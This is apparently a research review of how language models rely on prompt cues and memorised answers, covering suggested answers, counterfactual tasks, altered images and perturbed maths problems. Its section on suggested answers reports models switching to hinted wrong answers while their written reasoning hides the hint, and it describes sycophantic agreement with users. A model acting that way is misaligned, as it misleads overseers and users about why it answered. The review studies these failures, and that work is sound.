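It is less clear that the model was taking a shortcut here, since a persona gives no hint about which answer is right. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored 33% with a standard step-by-step prompt and 46% with the unrelated persona prompt. Both scores are low for a 2026 model of this size. The standard prompts may have done badly for a mundane reason, such as answers that ran too long or that the scoring program couldn't read.

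Batorski and colleagues also found prompts that made models choose the first option, answer wrongly or return an even number, usually more reliably than a direct command. But for the first two goals, the search for prompts favoured themes such as being first or misdirection, so those prompts hinted at the behaviour.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the instructions the same but altered about 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks. One version replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, another swapped two adjacent letters, and a third added fillers such as "um". On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the original text, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with replaced letters and 56.9% with swapped letters.

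Swapped letters lowered scores on these problems by 20 to 28 points for the four main models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and by 13 points for a 70-billion-parameter model. Newer models and longer reasoning did not help. Averaged over the four benchmarks, wrong keys lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.0 points and GPT-5.4's by 9.3 points, or by 14.7 points when GPT-5.4 reasoned at length.

Zhu and colleagues trace the losses to the way models split text into tokens. A misspelt word breaks into unusual fragments, which then receive too much of the model's attention. But the typing errors also destroy information. Most failures on the mathematics problems came from damaged numbers, and a swap that turns 48 into 84 changes the question. The fillers are a better test of reliance on irrelevant text, and they did almost no harm.

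### Suggested answers and written reasoning

Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that language models shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, but never mentioned the suggestion in their step-by-step reasoning (summarised in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). For example, a user might say they think the answer is A but are curious to hear the model's view. The reasoning would then give a reader a false account of why the model chose its answer.

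Reasoning models mention such cues more often, but not reliably. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Depending on the model, 20% to 45% of answers switched to the hinted option. Larger models were not less susceptible. For example, OLMo-3-7B switched 26% of the time and OLMo-3.1-32B switched 34%.

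The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint when the answer had switched.

| What the hint said about the wrong option | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

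The overall rate was 69.7% according to one AI judge and 82.6% by a second method, so these figures are approximate. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only 7% of the variation between models. The wording of the hints may matter more, since Young reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study with less explicit hints found 39%. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers given to users did.

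Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how a model's answer can stop depending on its written steps. They trained tiny models on chains of arithmetic such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where numbers wrap around at 97. To test whether a model used the middle step, they replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the final answer changed. The models used the step when few middle steps in the training data contained errors, but above a threshold of errors they ignored it and worked out the answer directly from the question. Longer training could also make a model switch from using the step to skipping it.

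In another experiment, the arithmetic was modulo 38 and the last operation was multiplication by a number c. The answer is always 0 when c is 0, and it is easier to guess than usual when c is 2 or 19. Wang and colleagues report that models skipped the middle step more often on these problems, and they compare these values of c to a professor's suggestion.

The test exaggerates the effect. When c is 0, changing the middle step cannot change the answer, and when c is 19, it leaves the answer the same half the time. Even a model that always used the middle step would keep its answer on about 52% of the problems with an easy c, compared with 8% of all problems. The experiments with errors in the training data are therefore better evidence that training can teach a model to skip steps.

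### When a suggestion is evidence

Following a suggestion is sometimes the right thing to do. Suppose a model gives option B a 60% chance of being right and option C a 20% chance, and a source then says the answer is C. If the source is right with probability q, and its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, the odds of C against B become

0.2 × q : 0.6 × (1 − q)/3 = q : (1 − q).

If the source suggesting C is right 30% of the time, the model should stay with B. If the source is right 90% of the time, C is nine times as likely as B, and the model should switch. A model that always follows suggestions, or always ignores them, therefore makes a mistake in one of these cases.

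Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that recent models' answers do depend on the source of a suggestion. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on questions that each model had answered correctly, adding a claim that a wrong option was right. The models switched to the wrong option more often when the claim came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that the switching did not come simply from a tendency to please the user.

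The models differed in how readily they changed their answers. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test with only incorrect user suggestions, but it also rejected most of the correct suggestions.

Consistency training can produce the same problem. Developers train a model to give the same answer with and without a cue, using its own answers to the plain questions as targets, so they don't need to know the right answers. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on one kind of cue, which reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with that cue and by an average of 37% with other kinds of cue.

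*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* compares four versions of consistency training on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four reduced the influence of wrong suggestions. The researchers then took questions that the models got wrong without a cue and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Training had reduced the influence of both kinds of suggestion by about the same amount. This is unsurprising, because a model can satisfy the training objective perfectly by ignoring the cue, and 80% of the training cues pointed to a wrong answer.

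The training's effectiveness also depended on where the cue was. Every training cue came before the question. When the experimenters moved the cue to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the wrong answers it caused. The models also still used the same internal route from cue to answer. Resetting a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, to their values without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors. Choosing training targets that took account of whether the cue was right did not solve the problem, and mostly made the training weaker against wrong cues as well.

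*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for other methods. Models that gave in less to unsupported pressure often became less likely to revise an answer when the user gave real evidence.

Training with rewards may do better. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with cues that were right half the time, so following them did not increase the reward. The model resisted wrong cues, including kinds absent from training, and did not lose accuracy when the cue was right. But a model that ignored all cues would also keep its usual accuracy when they were right, so this does not show that Qwen3-4B learned when to follow them.

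A model's resistance to suggested answers can also depend on how the suggestion is worded. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. Compared with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", stating that Luna is better and adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5-Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. The same change raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

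The newer models still went along with the user, however. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. A test that used only "right?" would not detect this.

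## Tasks that contradict what the model has memorised

A prompt can also conflict with what a model learned in pretraining. The sum 27 + 62 = 89 probably appears many times on the web, so a model may recall the answer without adding anything. A researcher can test whether the model can add by asking for the same sum in base 9. The procedure is the same as in base 10, except that there is no digit 9 and the solver carries at nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100, not the memorised 89.

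In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general test. They write a task as a function f_w that gives the right answer f_w(x) to a question x under conditions w, such as the number base in addition. A counterfactual variant keeps f and changes w. If a model has learned the general procedure, it should do about as well under the new conditions, as long as they don't make the questions harder. If it has learned answers or steps that work only under the usual conditions, its accuracy should fall.

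### Changed rules

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. In one, the models ran programs in an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In another, they judged chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

A model could also fail by overlooking the new rule, so each task came with a simpler question to check whether the model had understood the rule. For base 9, the question asked for the number that follows one such as 28 (the answer is 30). The table gives GPT-4's results for two-digit addition when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

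| Number base | Next-number check | Addition, no examples | Addition, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 usually understood base 9 but got only 38.6% of the sums right. That is still far above chance, because a guess would almost never be correct. On most of the other tasks, accuracy was also above chance but well below accuracy on the usual version. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of programs in ordinary Python and 24.8% in the altered version.

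The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. In base 8, GPT-4 was more accurate when it answered directly (82.3%) than when it reasoned step by step, perhaps because it had memorised some of the sums. Its accuracy fell much more with longer numbers in unfamiliar bases. On four-digit numbers, it was 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9.

Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and recall as the ends of a continuum. Models that did better on the usual tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too, which suggests part of the skill carries over. They also acknowledge that the two versions may differ in difficulty. For example, sums have slightly more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10.

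Some of these tests soon became easy. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a small experiment with number bases other than ten. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports nearly perfect scores for two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, on coding questions in which a condition changes and the model must work out the new result. The same models got less than half right when they first had to infer an unseen fact from what had already happened. Those questions are harder in general, so the lower score is weak evidence about memorised rules.

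Open models that specialise in code still have trouble with changed rules. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave such models the complete formal rules of a small C-like language. The models had to predict whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule the error would break. In one version of the language, the familiar operators swapped meanings, so that `*` meant division and `/` meant multiplication. As a result, `5 * 0` stopped the program and `5 / 0` did not. In another version, new symbols replaced the operators and keywords.

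The models did especially badly both with swapped operators and with new symbols, and they also did worse on longer and more complex programs. Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models rely on habits from pretraining instead of applying the rules in the prompt. The swapped operators test this directly, but the new symbols have no memorised meaning that could mislead a model. The failures with new symbols suggest that the models also have difficulty applying any unfamiliar set of rules.

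### Familiar puzzles with new answers

If a model does worse on an altered task that is easier than the original, difficulty can't be the explanation. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on "unpuzzles", trivial versions of mathematics and logic puzzles that are common on the web. The answer to one original puzzle is "no", which takes a proof by contradiction, and the answer to its trivial version is "yes". All the models did significantly worse on the trivial versions, and the researchers traced most of the failures to memorised web text.

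*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different solutions. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse on the altered versions, often reproducing the memorised solution or a justification that no longer fitted the puzzle.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models after post-training with rewards and found that size made little difference. When the rules contradicted what the models had memorised, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Each kept about 55% of its original accuracy. Developers have released much stronger models since these three studies, so the scores are most useful as evidence of how the errors arise.

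### Changed facts in tables and documents

Companies use language models to answer questions about their own data, which may differ from public knowledge. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, built two versions of a football database, one with real facts and one with changed details such as national capitals, club stadiums and players' dates of birth. They asked models 214 matched questions about each version and told them to use only the tables.

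For questions that needed one cell from one table, GPT-5.4-Mini was equally accurate on the real and altered tables. Its accuracy was 10.1 points lower on the altered tables when it had to combine tables, and 18.9 points lower when it also had to sort, count or compare records. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did better on the hardest questions, scoring 94.6% on the real tables and 89.2% on the altered ones, a difference of four questions out of 74. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that models often cited real-world facts instead of the table. A model may therefore read an altered value correctly but fail to use it in later steps. The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped.

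Unfamiliar content could also make reasoning harder even when it doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. An earlier benchmark, CofCa, reported that models did worse on fictitious documents than on factual ones. But the two sets contained different passages and questions, and Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemoReason* that the whole gap could be explained by the fictitious set being harder.

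They avoided the problem by writing both versions from the same template. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, ten times per article. Rules kept each new document coherent. Events had to stay in the same order, and if an article reported fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. An AI agent drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them over about 200 hours, changing almost half of the question-answer pairs.

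The score for each question is the model's average accuracy on the ten fictitious versions minus its accuracy on the real one. A model that answers the real question correctly and gets eight of the ten fictitious ones right scores −20 points. The table gives overall accuracy for six of the nine models. The last column gives what Tighidet and colleagues call the shortcut rate, the share of wrong answers to fictitious reasoning questions that matched the answer to the real version.

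| Model | Real documents | Fictitious documents | Gap (points) | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 | 2.2% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 | 1.1% |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 | 3.2% |

The gap was larger on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, where all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the fictitious versions. The drop was generally largest on questions that needed inference but no calculation or dates, so harder arithmetic cannot be the main cause. When the answer stayed the same in both versions, only three models did significantly worse on the fictitious one, which suggests that invented names alone do not make a document much harder to read.

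The shortcut rate was at most 3.2%, and Tighidet and colleagues conclude that models rarely skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer. However, this is a weak test of recall, because a fictitious document no longer names the Apollo programme and so contains little that would lead a model to the memorised answer. Memory may matter more in the real documents, where it can supply the right answer after the model has misread or miscalculated something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 4.3% of the real questions wrong and 7.7% of the fictitious ones, so familiarity may have prevented more than two-fifths of the errors it would otherwise have made on the real questions.

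In another experiment, Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of names and numbers they replaced. Accuracy fell as the share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the documents became fully fictitious. A half-altered document can attach invented facts to a real person or place, which conflicts with what the model has learned, whereas a fully invented document is unfamiliar but doesn't create that conflict.

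Neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably closed the accuracy gap between real and fictitious documents. GPT-OSS 120B was more accurate than GPT-OSS 20B on both, but its gap was about the same. More reasoning effort did not significantly shrink the 20B model's gap. On reasoning questions, the version of OLMo-3 trained to reason at length beat the ordinary version by 15.0 points with real documents and 12.6 with fictitious ones.

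### Pictures of familiar things

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also answer from memory when the image contradicts what they have memorised. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in pictures of well-known things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count features such as the stripes or legs.

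The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of picture, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual count. Their accuracy was 2.1% on animals and 6.1% on logos. On optical illusions, where the questions had yes-or-no answers, they scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Without the illusions, the average would be about 11%.

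The background seemed to prompt the usual answer. When the researchers removed it, the share of usual answers fell by 40.58 points, but accuracy rose by only 21.09 points, to 38.14%. Many of the new answers were therefore still wrong, so the models also had trouble counting. The necessary information was available to them, since a simple classifier trained on the output of their vision encoders counted legs with 95.26% accuracy.

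On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, then fell. Answers that matched the usual count kept becoming rarer, so the errors after long reasoning were mostly other miscounts. This is a correlation, and a model may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for it. When o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the picture, its accuracy kept rising the longer it took, but it used them on only 29.66% of questions.

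Larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, tended to do worse than smaller ones and gave the usual answer about 1.26 times as often. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did about as badly as the five main models.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested how well 16 vision-language models count, using 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%.

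These scores are higher than those Vo and colleagues found, but that does not mean the problem is shrinking, because many of the edits in CounterCount are more conspicuous, such as a giraffe with five heads, and the counts are mostly small. The four-option format explains little of the difference, since accuracy was still 46.8% when the models had to supply the number themselves. The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual count in 64% to 67% of answers when the edit removed something and 22% to 36% when it added something.

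Alzahrani and colleagues tested four open model families at more than one size. In three of them, larger versions did better on altered pictures, which gives some support to the removal view. In the fourth, Gemma-3, larger versions did worse. The researchers also tried several ways of getting models to rely on the picture.

| Change | Effect on accuracy with altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Calling the subject "animal" instead of, say, "parrot" | Almost none |
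| Blurring everything except the parts to count | +4.3 points |
| Telling the model that some pictures are altered and to count only what it sees | +4.3 points |
| Letting the model reason at length (four models) | +3.8 points |
| Increasing the model's attention to the parts to count (14 open models) | +3.3 points |

Removing the subject's name made no difference, so the models must have been recognising the subject from the picture. The last row is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model and marked the relevant part of each picture by hand. All the gains are small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures.

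Things that usually occur together can also mislead a model about a picture. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, for example, an umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining when the sun is visible. The researchers looked for such cues in GPT-4o's errors on existing image questions, then generated pictures with and without each suspected cue. They kept 124 cues for which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the cue was present.

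o4-mini scored 51.5% on the generated pictures with a misleading cue and 82.0% on ordinary questions. The ordinary questions were a random sample from the same sources, so they may also have been easier in other ways. Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters did better than the 11-billion version on ordinary questions, 78.2% against 73.1%, but worse on the misleading pictures, 38.1% against 42.6%. Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on those pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%. The fine-tuning described earlier had a larger effect. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 35.2% to 78.4% on real questions with cues it had not trained on, at a cost of about 14 points in overall performance.

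### Unfamiliar tasks are harder for people too

The main objection to these tests is that people also become slower and less accurate when a familiar task changes. Someone who adds easily in base 10 will need more time in base 9 and will probably make mistakes, but this wouldn't show that the person can't reason. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people would do well on their altered tasks if they had enough time.

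An altered task can also require an extra skill. In letter-string problems, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and applies the same change to another. Researchers made these problems unfamiliar by shuffling the alphabet. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that the solver must then also count each letter's position in the new alphabet. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code to find the positions, and significantly worse when it couldn't. Language models' earlier failures on the shuffled problems may therefore have come from poor counting rather than an inability to see analogies.

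A drop in accuracy on an altered task shows only that memory helped on the usual version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered over 92% of questions about invented documents, and it cannot have got those answers from memory of the real subjects. The kind of error is often more informative than the size of the drop. A slip in base-9 addition can produce almost any number, but a model that recalls the base-10 sum will give that sum. By this test, most of the errors in CounterCount came from memory, since the models gave the usual count far more often than any other wrong answer.

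The objection also has less force when people find the altered version easy. People did much better than the models on the altered puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL*. In CounterCount, they scored 98.9% on ordinary pictures and 97.5% on altered ones, although they saw each picture for only a few seconds. These scores somewhat overstate how reliable one person is, because each answer was the majority vote of 25 people. In Vo and colleagues' harder test, people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

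## Mathematics problems with changed names, numbers and clauses

Changing a task's rules may make it harder, but changing only the names and numbers in a school word problem should not, because the steps to the answer stay the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues used this idea to build GSM-Symbolic from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations.

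### From one problem to fifty

GSM-Symbolic turns 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. In one question, Sophie gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the toys to a stated total. The solver must find how many balls were in the tube. The template allows 5 to 100 of each of the first three toys, 85 to 200 balls, and a total of 100 to 500. The table shows the original and two instances that these rules allow.

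| Version | Child | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nephew | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Instance 1 | Cousin | 40 | 25 | 12 | 177 | 100 |
| Instance 2 | Brother | 63 | 17 | 48 | 240 | 112 |

In each case, the solver adds the first three numbers and subtracts the sum from the total.

The researchers generated 50 questions from each template, 5,000 in all, and divided them into 50 tests of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart. New numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did, and most models did better on the original questions than on the variants.

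Some versions were longer. For example, a question about the price of a phone call gained a third rate after 25 minutes and then a discount on large bills. Another version, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. The table gives accuracy for five models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
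| Gemma2-2b-it | 46.0% | 40.1% | 4.5% | 15.7% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Extra clauses make a question harder because each one usually adds a calculation. A model that gets each calculation right 95% of the time will get three in a row right 86% of the time and six in a row 74% of the time. The other two columns are better evidence about shortcuts because their changes leave the required steps the same.

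### Are the drops larger than chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the spread between the 50 tests is unsurprising. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. Gemma2-9b-it averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

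Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a solver who understands a question should get every version of it right. Gemma2-9b sometimes failed to, even when only the names changed. The two arguments are compatible. The spread is no larger than chance would produce, but a model whose success on a simple question depends on chance is still unreliable.

The ICLR Blogposts article also pointed out that the toy template cannot produce the original question, because the original's total and answer are both below the allowed ranges. It estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original's. That 4.5-point difference is not far below the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template.

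Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 open-weight models. They used a statistical model that treats the questions as a random sample.

The 5,000 variants come from 100 templates, so they are not 5,000 separate pieces of evidence. A model that can't handle percentages will probably fail all 50 versions of a percentage question, so the last 49 failures add little to the first. A different 100 templates might also have produced a larger drop in accuracy, or none. An analysis that ignores this can mistake the peculiarities of a few questions for a general weakness.

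Their statistical model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + βV + u,

where p is the chance of a right answer and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u is how easy that question is for the language model, and all versions of a question share it. It is a random effect, meaning that the analysis treats each question's u as a draw from a wider population of questions. The number β then measures the effect of being a variant. The researchers estimated β 2,000 times for each language model, each time on a new random draw from the 100 questions, and called the effect significant if about 97.5% of the estimates fell on the same side of zero.

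By this test, 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. Testing that many models makes false positives more likely, and after a correction for this, only phi-2's change remained significant, a fall from 60.0% to 39.7%.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain systematically larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said their range did not increase significantly. After accounting for the size of the numbers, the drop was insignificant in four of the eight models. In five of the eight, it was also insignificant with each of four other prompt formats. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation, which suggests a problem with arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

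A statistically insignificant drop may still be real, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a difference of a few points in one model. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, but these results are not independent, since every model was tested on the same original questions and the same larger numbers. For most of these models, new names and numbers caused at most a modest loss, and part of it was probably due to harder arithmetic.

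The re-evaluation left out GSM-NoOp and the versions with extra clauses, as well as OpenAI's closed models and all more recent models. It therefore does not address the largest drops in the original study.

### A clause that changes nothing

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced GSM-IC, a test that adds irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. Models sometimes used these sentences in their calculations. The irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp are harder to dismiss. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

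The largest drop was Phi-3-mini's, from 83.7% on GSM8K to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. The ICLR Blogposts article confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original questions. Size helped less than it appears to from the raw scores. Gemma2-9b-it lost 57 percentage points compared with the same kind of questions without the added clause, and Gemma2-27b-it lost 58.

Some of the clauses are more clearly irrelevant than others. One question gives today's prices, mentions that prices were 10% cheaper last year and asks for the cost now. O1-preview wrongly took 10% off. Another asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Two models left out the donated items, and a person might do the same, since the word "if" suggests that the donation matters.

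*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested whether such ambiguity explains the drop. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses in the same style. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. A clause offering a discount for buying 50 or more anchors passed because the customer in the question buys fewer. A clause saying that three of a player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three did not pass.

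With all the clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same drop as the original study found. With only the clauses that passed, the drop was 0 to 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was one of the original 25 models, so this difference comes from the questions rather than two years of progress.

One weakness of this check is that a language model decided which clauses to keep, and it may have removed those that specifically mislead language models. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the drop was not significant on its selection either. The result makes it likely that much of GSM-NoOp measures how a model interprets an odd question. People rarely mention a detail such as small kiwis without a reason, so a model that tries to use the detail is following a rule that usually works in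 conversation.

### New stories and graded changes

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changed the story of a problem but kept its numbers and answer. For example, a question about a plague that infects people became one about a spreading rumour. People checked every variant. The researchers tested 12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and also rewrote the stories in GSM-Symbolic and in GSM-Plus, an earlier set with many kinds of change. The table gives the average drop in accuracy compared with GSM8K.

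| Change to the problems | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.2 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 |
| New story | 4.0 |
| Many kinds of change (GSM-Plus) | 5.4 |
| New names, numbers and story | 8.3 |
| GSM-Plus with a new story | 13.5 |

Reasoning models did only slightly better than other models, and newer ones did not always outperform older ones. On the last set, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort lost 9.1 points and GPT-5.1 lost 18.4.

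These losses overstate how often an ordinary rewording causes an error. The method discards some of the variants that three other models all solved, because they may be too easy. At the strictest setting, which discards all of them, the average drop rate rises to about 28%. Some new stories also add a step. In one problem, a shopper has $11 left from $1,100. In the rewritten version, she has 1% of her money left, so the solver must first calculate that amount.

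Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used a language model to alter the 100 questions that GSM-Symbolic started from, at up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks confirmed that the answers had not changed. The table gives each model's accuracy, with heavily altered questions counting for more.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
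|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Spelling errors and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding on the same topic | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

The two stronger models were almost unaffected by everything except conflicting instructions, such as a fake command from an administrator, which agrees with the removal view for the other cues. GPT-4o-mini lost more than 20 points of accuracy to irrelevant sentences that had passed a check for irrelevance, so ambiguity does not explain every such failure. The weakest model, Phi4-mini, lost no accuracy to these sentences, so susceptibility does not simply fall as models get better.

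Golsefid also made some questions unanswerable. All four models usually flagged missing essential information. When a question rested on an impossible premise, the three stronger models flagged it only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic, while Phi4-mini flagged it 47% of the time. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, but the models flagged missing information under the same prompt. They seem to do the usual calculation when a question looks like a normal word problem and contains all the necessary numbers.

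### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) used a shorter problem. Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, since Alice is also his sister.

The researchers wrote four versions that differ only in the numbers and the order of brothers and sisters, and asked GPT-4 each one 60 times. GPT-4 almost never gave the right answer (5) when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always gave the right answer (2) when she had four brothers and one sister. Asking the model to think carefully did not remove the difference.

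Control questions ruled out simpler explanations by showing that models could add Alice's brothers and sisters, say how many brothers her sister has, and count the girls in the family, which requires including Alice. The models could do the necessary steps separately but did not combine them reliably. They also tended to repeat the same wrong answers, so asking several times and taking the most common answer did not help.

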